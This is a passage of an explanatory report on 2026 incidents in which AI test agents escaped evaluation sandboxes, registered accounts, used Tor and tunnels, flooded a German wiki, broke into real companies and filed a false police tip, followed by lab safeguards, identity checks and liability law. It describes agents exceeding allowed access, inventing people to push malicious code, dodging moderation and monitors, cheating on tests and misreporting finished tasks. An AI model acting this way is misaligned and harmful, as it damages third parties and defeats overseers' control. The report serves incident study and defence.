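| Sign of mining | What is known about the agents | Would it have raised an alarm? |
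|---|---|---|
| Long, heavy processor use | Their activity rose and fell sharply from day to day | Probably not |
| Contact with mining pools | No investigator has reported any mining | Almost certainly not |
| Mass sign-up | They mainly used an open endpoint and other people's credentials | Probably not at Modal or Organization 1 |
| Unpaid bills | The container belonged to an existing Modal customer | Probably not, though the customer's bill may have risen |

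Processor use is the least certain of the four. According to noze's daily totals, Hugging Face recovered nearly seven times as many actions from 11 July as from the day before. Many were web requests or short commands, which need little computing. But Hugging Face did not recover every action, and some of the agents' programs may have used the processor heavily. Even then, heavy use would have had an innocent explanation in an application built to compile and run submitted code.

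Sign-up checks might have mattered more on other services. Swarm traces reports that agents tried to build software to solve CAPTCHAs so they could open accounts. But an agent that already has 14 working credentials for a service has little need to register there, and its activity looks like that of 14 established users. GitLab's method of linking accounts by payment card would not have connected these accounts, because they presumably belonged to different people. Comparing where requests came from might have connected them, if many came from the same unfamiliar machine.

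Searching for port scans, as mybinder.org's operators do, is a better way to detect this kind of intruder. Much the same sign led to OpenAI's alert of 27 June. On a public compute service, the search would detect the agents only if they scanned other machines from that service, and no report establishes that they did so from the container on Modal.

The security company Elastic lists signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed in the commands. Agents repeated actions that had already worked, followed skilled attacks with malformed commands, and searched for the names of test tasks. These signs help investigators recognise an agent, but only if they are already reading the commands.

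Elastic recommends detecting intruders by concentrating on what they have to accomplish, such as collecting credentials and then using them from an unusual place. Elastic sells software that does this and demonstrated it on a simulation of the attack, which doesn't prove that it would have caught the real one. The approach works best for a victim, who can see both the theft of a credential and its later use. A host like Modal sees mainly what happens on its own machines, and would often need the victim's help to recognise a stolen credential.

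## Other test agents that used wikis, tunnels and new accounts

Between late July and early September 2026, a British government institute, Anthropic and four independent researchers each found other test agents using public services in ways nobody had approved. Testers had connected most of these agents to the internet, on purpose or by mistake, so the agents did not have to break out of a sealed environment as the July agents had.

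### The AI Security Institute's exercise

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do, including how well they hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one such test in late July consisted of 122 runs with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a flag. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and arranged for the developers' filters against hacking to be switched off.

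In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, should be treated with some caution because AISI traced most of the actions to one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

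OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also picked up and used a GitHub access token that another company's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had exposed in public. While looking for a way into the simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside naming and tunnelling providers. Naming services link a web name to a machine's numerical address, and tunnelling services give a public address to a machine that the internet could not otherwise reach.

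The model then used a public tunnelling service to expose a server inside its test environment. The server held code for exploiting a known flaw in software on the simulated network. The attempt failed, and OpenAI knows of no outside machine that contacted the server. The model probably looked to the tunnelling provider like a developer showing a client an unfinished website.

Mythos 5 did more serious things. One agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor and stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI says that its general security monitoring caught the traffic and that it had no system for watching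 the exercise as it ran.

AISI found no resulting harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. Willison quotes a passage from the technical report in which AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

#### What the agents had not been told

The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but not what the agents could use the internet for. AISI counts this omission among the likely causes, and says it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents overstepped even in some runs where they had everything they needed.

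Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but other AISI tests suggest they would not have been enough. The Decoder reports on hacking tests in which every task had clear rules and an intended solution. All five models AISI examined still cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6%. These figures include shortcuts inside the simulation, so they cannot be compared directly with the 10 runs out of 122.

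AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access in a test. It is also building tighter network controls, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task can be solved by permitted means.

### The German wiki

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had left messages on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for software developers. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen had found the messages while looking for unauthorised AI behaviour, and had published their findings the day before. TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* says they documented about 18,000 posts, while Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits on the wiki. The difference may be posts on other sites, since the agents had tried several public pages first.

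These agents were taking a timed test in looking up facts and were not supposed to attack anything. Each of the five rounds asked for a statistic about a state or country. Many agents worked through the same questions in the same order at different speeds, so one that was ahead could post answers for those behind. One posted a figure for Nevada, and another got the same question 20 minutes later and answered it at once.

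*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 different names and that, besides sharing answers, they discussed getting around OpenAI's restrictions, attacking the wiki and posing as its moderators.

#### What it cost the wiki

According to TNW's later and fuller account, OpenAI agents were on a German wiki for just over four weeks, from 24 May to 22 June, and one of the wiki's moderators noticed their posts on 2 June but took them for spam. TNW's earlier *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reported that nobody noticed until late August.

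The worst week began on 16 June, when the agents made about 13,000 edits. The moderator was deleting around 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Some agents worked out the order in which the moderator deleted pages and named their backup copies so that they would be deleted last. The moderator restored the front page nine times and, after the agents had stopped, spent another five weeks cleaning up.

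They stopped the day after visitors from OpenAI-linked addresses first appeared in the wiki's logs. This suggests that someone at OpenAI found the messages and ended the runs, about ten weeks before the company publicly acknowledged them. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face intrusion does not mention the wiki.

#### Why the finders think these were different agents

The finders think this group was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The wiki agents had internet access by design. They never mentioned OpenAI's package store, where the July agents kept their message board, or any other board. This omission is fairly good evidence, because agents that knew of a second board would probably have mentioned it in thousands of posts. The July agents also had a different task, a hacking test.

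The agents made little use of relays. They opened tunnels through four public services and sent 197 edits, about 1% of the posts, through Tor and rented cloud machines. Logs linked other activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. About half the accounts also had names referring to OpenAI, though anyone could have chosen those.

*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that a group of volunteers later looked for similar traces and by 10 September had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most finds consisted of a few posts that nobody had traced to a company. In a more serious case, agents used exposed credentials to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site, the researcher Kenneth DeGraff told Fortune (2026).

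### Claude on real companies' systems

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All three incidents involved exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

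| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
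| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three unplanned cases. OpenAI reports a case much like the first, also from an Irregular exercise, in which one of its models attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The two companies' models may have attacked the same business.

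Mythos 5 had to open accounts to publish its package. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, asked for an email address, and getting one required a phone number. Mythos 5 could not find a free number, and its several attempts to get money for one failed. It then found another free email provider that let it register. The phone check delayed Mythos 5 but did not stop it, because not every provider used one.

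PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then a security company's scanner had installed it, and Claude had stolen the company's credentials and used them to go further into its systems. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed an intrusion.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion in a set of transcripts that its review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

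Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed them to both kinds of failure. It said the models had reasoned away signs that the targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later explanation fits better, because Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

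#### The false tip and other October disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behaviour, some of it on US government websites. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link shorteners to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. The July agents had also used a link shortener, mainly for storage.

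The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, one of those pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, saying it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

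Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. That seems fair for the false tip, but only because the site's spam filter worked.

### What the laboratories changed

#### Anthropic

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and had restarted them with new protections by the end of August. A classifier, a program that labels actions as allowed or suspicious, now checks for agents that try to escape or that unexpectedly reach the internet. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

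Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must agree to similar rules. They have to keep tests offline by default, verify this before each test, and confirm that the task can be solved. Anthropic also wants prompts to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than state that it has no access. If that statement is false, as it was at Irregular, the model has reason to think everything it encounters is simulated.

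In October Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한 모델* (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the tasks might have prevented some of the failures.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI had already slowed some of its training in August. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filtering and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped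 it by hand.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and decided not to resume training the model involved. It set out its later rules on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises them:

- The most advanced models train without any internet connection, behind three layers of isolation.
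- If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically and calls security staff.
- A central control system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It does not rely on researchers having built a stop function into their own programs.
- If the control system itself fails, the models' output stops too.

### How well the changes work

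The September escape is the best public test of OpenAI's monitoring. The alert came within 15 minutes, whereas in July agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to shut down their tests. That is a large improvement, but only in one case. A shutdown also failed during the September escape, a problem the central control system is meant to fix. OpenAI has given the 35-second limit but no record of how the system has performed in a real emergency.

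OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI has strengthened its defences, but finding so many gaps makes it more likely that others remain.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that serious intrusions were rare, but it provides little evidence about the new measures, because most of the activity probably came before them. A check of Anthropic's recent internal evaluations found no agent that had broken through the sandbox to reach off-limits outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations, the kind of mistake that had exposed the real companies. Anthropic has not published how often its classifier misses an escape.

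Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents. The model tried to break out and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much. Removing such tasks from training therefore probably reduces this behavior. However, another language model simulated the computers under attack, and agents may behave differently on real ones.

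Cutting off the internet has the clearest effect, since an agent without a connection cannot open an account or post on a wiki. It works only if the connection is actually closed, and Irregular and Anthropic wrongly assumed it was. OpenAI's offline rule stops applying before a model's public release, when employees start using the model in their own work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training, filters and monitoring.

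## Identity checks and responsibility when the user is an AI agent

An agent with internet access can fill in a sign-up form. In 2026, test agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models opened accounts that nobody had approved, and at least one large host began inviting agents to register on a person's behalf. Providers now have to decide what they need to know about the person or company behind an agent, while courts and lawmakers have to decide who is liable when an agent uses someone else's machine to do harm.

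### What a sign-up check proves

Most sign-up checks show that a user controls something, such as a mailbox or a card. Only identity document checks are meant to establish who the user is.

| Check | What passing it shows | How much still holds for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | The user can read a mailbox | Very little, since agents have opened mailboxes themselves |
| Phone code | The user can receive messages at a number | Some, though an agent can look for a service that doesn't ask for one |
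| Payment card | The user has working card details | The card still leads to an owner, who may have lent it to the agent or lost it to a thief |
| CAPTCHA | The user can solve a puzzle | Little against the best models, more if the service also examines how they solve it |
| Identity document and selfie | The user has a document that matches a face | The most, according to tests from 2025 |

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models solve CAPTCHAs. On plain pages, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved an average of 90% across ten kinds of puzzle, while the other seven averaged between 9% and 74%. On harder versions of five of the puzzles, Opus 4.6 solved 62%.

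The scores fell much further when the test also checked whether a model's clicks and drags were consistent with a genuine attempt to solve the puzzle. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, at 45%. Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to 24% on the same eight kinds of puzzle. Newer models probably do better, but real services can examine more signals than this test did.

Even a check that agents pass only 45% of the time gives weak protection if a service allows several attempts. If the attempts were independent, an agent would pass at least once in five tries about 95% of the time.

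### The RepliBench scores

Opening an account is one step towards running on someone else's machine. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, tested whether models could do everything needed to copy themselves across the internet without human help. A model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep access to them.

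AISI divided this into 20 groups of tasks and ran them in a closed environment, simulating outside services where possible. One task was to open an Amazon cloud account, which included simulated email and text-message checks. Another was to pass a simple version of the identity check that banks use, which required a selfie and a matching identity document.

The best of the seven models had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine groups. Ten attempts may be realistic for sign-up, since a rejected applicant can often try again.

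The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and choosing suitable machines, but they failed the identity check completely. AISI expected the identity check scores to improve substantially because image generators had advanced since the test. Some low scores may understate the models' abilities, because models sometimes refused a task or claimed to have finished one they had not started.

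AISI reported in December 2025 that, by that summer, two models had a success rate above 60% on 11 of the 20 task groups. The best model of early 2023 had scored less than 5%. Models were still better at obtaining computing power and money than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The combined figure doesn't show how the models did on the identity check, and AISI warns that its tasks are simpler than real ones.

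RepliBench tested each step separately, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models have since completed the whole sequence, breaking into simple targets and copying themselves there. An agent that takes over a machine, or finds an open endpoint as the July agents did, does not have to pass a sign-up check.

### Hosts that let agents register

Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April that agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions and buy web addresses for their users. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to put a new website online. The process, which Cloudflare designed with the payments company Stripe, works as follows:

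1. The agent looks through a catalogue of services and picks the ones it needs.
2. Stripe vouches for the user, who has already signed in there. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and issues a credential that the agent can use.
3. Stripe supplies a payment token, so Cloudflare can charge the user without the agent seeing a card number.

A person still has to accept Cloudflare's terms. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

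This gives Cloudflare more than an email confirmation would, because the account can be traced to someone with a Stripe account. But Cloudflare doesn't explain in its announcement how thoroughly Stripe has checked that person's identity. Cloudflare also invites any platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's role, so a platform with lax sign-up checks could let in people whom Cloudflare would otherwise have questioned.

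The spending cap mainly protects the user from a runaway bill. It would do little to protect strangers, since a relay can cost a few dollars a month.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a similar system called KYAPay, which combines verified identity claims and payment details in one token. An agent can present this token to a service it has never used, and register and pay in a single step.

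### Should every agent have an accountable owner?

KYA stands for "know your agent" and is named after the "know your customer" checks at banks. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that a firm establish who operates an agent, which legal person stands behind it, what it may do, and who can stop it if something goes wrong. The firm would have to keep checking, because an agent's model and tools can change after it registers.

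*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. Each agent would carry a credential that can be traced to a responsible person or company and lists what that owner has authorised. If the agent asked for something outside the list, the organisation could refuse or consult the owner. The owner would also get a verifiable record of what the agent had done, which could help in a dispute with the organisation.

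The July intrusion shows why a victim would want this, since a credential naming OpenAI would have told Hugging Face whom to call.

But the July agents would probably not have shown such a credential, because they were using other people's credentials. A service that admits only registered agents also has to recognise unregistered ones, which can pose as people. If CAPTCHAs can't reliably tell agents from people, the service has to identify its human users as well. That would exclude some of the people free services exist to help, such as the student without a bank card who wrote to GitLab, and it would end anonymous use of hosts like mybinder.org.

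*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese design that would reduce the loss of privacy. A national identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security verifies each person once. A separate body then links each of that person's agents to the verified identity. Each agent carries proof that it is linked to a verified person, but the proof doesn't contain the person's name.

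This lets someone register a new agent without another identity check, but it also makes it easier to lend a verified identity to someone else's agents, a weakness the paper acknowledges. A service also has to trust the organizations that hold the link between agent and person, which may worry users who are more afraid of the police than of hackers.

One owner may run hundreds of copies of an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes registering legal entities through which agents would act. An agent would present a digitally signed credential, and the other party would verify it much as a browser verifies a website. By the paper's estimate, each check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds, a negligible delay when an agent opens an account. The proposal could make it clearer which entity is liable, but a person might hide behind the entity unless the registry records who controls it.

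No common standard for identifying AI agents exists yet. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the US standards agency NIST has begun work on agent identity, while companies increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats. It also treats who an agent acts for and how reliably it behaves as separate questions. The July agents belonged to one of the best-known companies in the industry, and a check of their owner would have raised no concern.

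### The US proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department was concerned that foreign hackers rented American machines, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. Foreign resellers of American services would have had to verify customers too.

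The proposal grew out of a 2021 presidential order. When the department first asked for views that year, commenters said hosts had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method. Some predicted identity checks would fail because skilled hackers would avoid them, and many worried about the cost.

Free services would probably have fallen under the rule. The definition quoted by Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, includes "complimentary or 'trial' offerings" that let customers run software they choose. This fits build runners, notebook hosts and code sandboxes well. It may also cover online judges, though their users can run a program only to have it scored. According to the law firm Fenwick, the department also counted proxy and name-resolution services, so the rule might have covered some of the naming and tunnelling providers where GPT-5.6 Sol registered.

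The duty applied to customers with accounts, however, and mybinder.org doesn't use accounts. The rule would not have identified the July agents either, because they held no account with Modal and OpenAI isn't foreign. The proposal fits PURPLEURCHIN much better. If its operator was in South Africa, as Unit 42 believes, GitHub would have had to verify a foreign customer's identity for each of some 22,400 accounts.

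The hosting industry's best argument was that the duty was broad and vague. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the definition lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and that the department had not explained what an adequate check would involve. It wanted the department to support programmes for deterring abuse first. The proposal allowed exemptions for providers with good programmes of this kind. Such a programme might suit a free host better than collecting passports, because a provider that watches for port scans could stop an abuser who has valid identity documents.

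The proposal has apparently not become law. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised, based on a copy from March 2025.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using advanced chips remotely to avoid export restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence for such chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent company is based there.

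To comply with the rule, a data centre has to find out who owns its large customers. The rule probably won't affect free notebooks or build runners, because each user gets too little computing there to count as significant.

### Who answers for the July intrusion?

#### The host

Modal's best argument, which builds on the statement Willison reproduces, is that its isolation held and it could not review every application its customers built. If hosts were held responsible for whatever their customers exposed, they might ban all public applications, including harmless ones.

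However, the host decides whether a sandbox can reach the whole internet by default, and it can see connections that neither the victim nor the customer sees. Modal's responsibility would be greater if it had noticed the agents' traffic and done nothing, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

#### The customer

The owner of the CyberGym application could have prevented its misuse with the least effort, by requiring a login or blocking outbound connections. The application's purpose was to run code from strangers.

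The owner can reply that it offered a grading service to researchers, and that the agents exploited it to take administrative control. That makes the owner a victim too. Its carelessness doesn't excuse what the agents did, just as leaving a car unlocked doesn't excuse a thief who uses it in a robbery. But the carelessness could matter in a civil case if Hugging Face argued that a reasonable operator would have foreseen the danger.

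#### The developer

OpenAI chose the task, reduced the models' safeguards and let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June. Only OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning. In its August report, it called the incident a failure of alignment as well as security, meaning that both the models' behaviour and the barriers around them were at fault.

OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal settings. This supports holding the developer responsible, because it suggests that OpenAI's choices about the test affected the risk far more than anything Modal or its customer did. OpenAI's best defence is that it meant the agents to attack only their assigned targets in a closed environment, and that they went beyond their instructions.

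### The problem of intent

Schneier asked why the government wasn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In the post on Schneier on Security, he compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that spread through thousands of computers in 1988. He said the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

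One reader replied that prosecutors had proved Morris's intent, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. The reader thought there should be a prosecution but expected none.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that the part of the Act covering reckless damage might apply. They argue that a company could be reckless if it disabled the safeguards on a model built to exploit software and left it connected to an outside network. All three are lawyers at Ballard Spahr, a firm that advises companies on such cases.

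But the provision requires that someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", even though recklessness is enough for the resulting damage. No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court to treat the agents' aims as the company's, and Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

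The Morris case helps a prosecutor less than it first appears to, because Morris wrote his worm to enter computers he had no permission to use. The appeals court upheld his conviction even though the worm spread without further direction and he had not meant to do the damage. Cohen and colleagues also cite a case in which a court let a claim against Porsche proceed after the company deliberately sent a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car.

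The CyberGym application accepted code from anyone, so running code there may not have been unauthorised access. Taking full control of the container and using other people's credentials are much harder to defend.

Hugging Face could sue without waiting for a prosecutor, since the Act lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation bring a civil claim. The standard of proof would be lower than in a prosecution, but Hugging Face would still have to show a violation, which again raises the question of intent. An ordinary negligence claim might be easier, because it would depend on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

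In June 2026, a month before the intrusion, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. The order may make prosecutors more willing to try a case, but it can't change what the Act requires them to prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced a safeguard and what containment they relied on. Such a record could show that a company took care, but also that it knew the risk.

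Britain may have a similar gap. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the relevant Act dates from 1990, and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be an offence. Such an offence would avoid the problem of the agents' intent, because it would apply to the people who released them. But it could deter legitimate security research unless the law made clear what precautions were enough.

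### What officials have demanded

In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, mainly to ask for more details of the incident. Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena, two days before OpenAI published its technical report. There is a good case for seeking information first, because whether OpenAI was reckless depends largely on what its staff knew after the alert of 27 June, and OpenAI holds most of the records that would show this.

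If there were a duty to report incidents, officials would not have to ask about them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that the European Union's AI Act includes such a duty, with important limits. The paper recommends that regulators interpret the duty broadly so that events like the July intrusion don't go unreported. European regulators could also share what they learn with American ones.

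### Proposals to make developers pay

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would address the main weakness of the hacking law, because a developer could no longer escape responsibility just by not having intended the attack.

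The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill based on strict liability, under which a victim need not prove the developer was careless. Its best argument is that a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to make an AI model safe before releasing it, and knows far more about the model than a victim could learn. The bill would also void contracts that shift the cost onto others, so a developer couldn't require its customers to pay for harm its models cause.

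The strongest objection to holding developers liable is that they don't control everything done with their models. Somebody probably set up hackerbot-claw to attack open-source projects with Anthropic's Claude. If Anthropic alone had to pay for the damage, that person would have less reason to be careful. The model bill partly addresses this by leaving existing negligence claims in place, so a victim could still sue the person who ran the agent.

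A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as a product manufacturer and let courts divide responsibility among developers, distributors and deployers according to how much each contributed to the harm. In July, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it would probably have borne most of the responsibility. Modal and the owner of the CyberGym application neither distributed nor deployed the model, and a claim against them would probably have to rest on ordinary negligence.

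Responsibility would be harder to divide in AISI's exercise. Anthropic built Mythos 5, but AISI gave it internet access, arranged for the filters to be off and wrote the incomplete instructions. The bill makes an exception when someone else alters a model substantially and unforeseeably. If Anthropic agreed to switch off the filters, it could hardly call their absence unforeseeable. But AISI would struggle to blame Anthropic for the instructions, since AISI wrote them.
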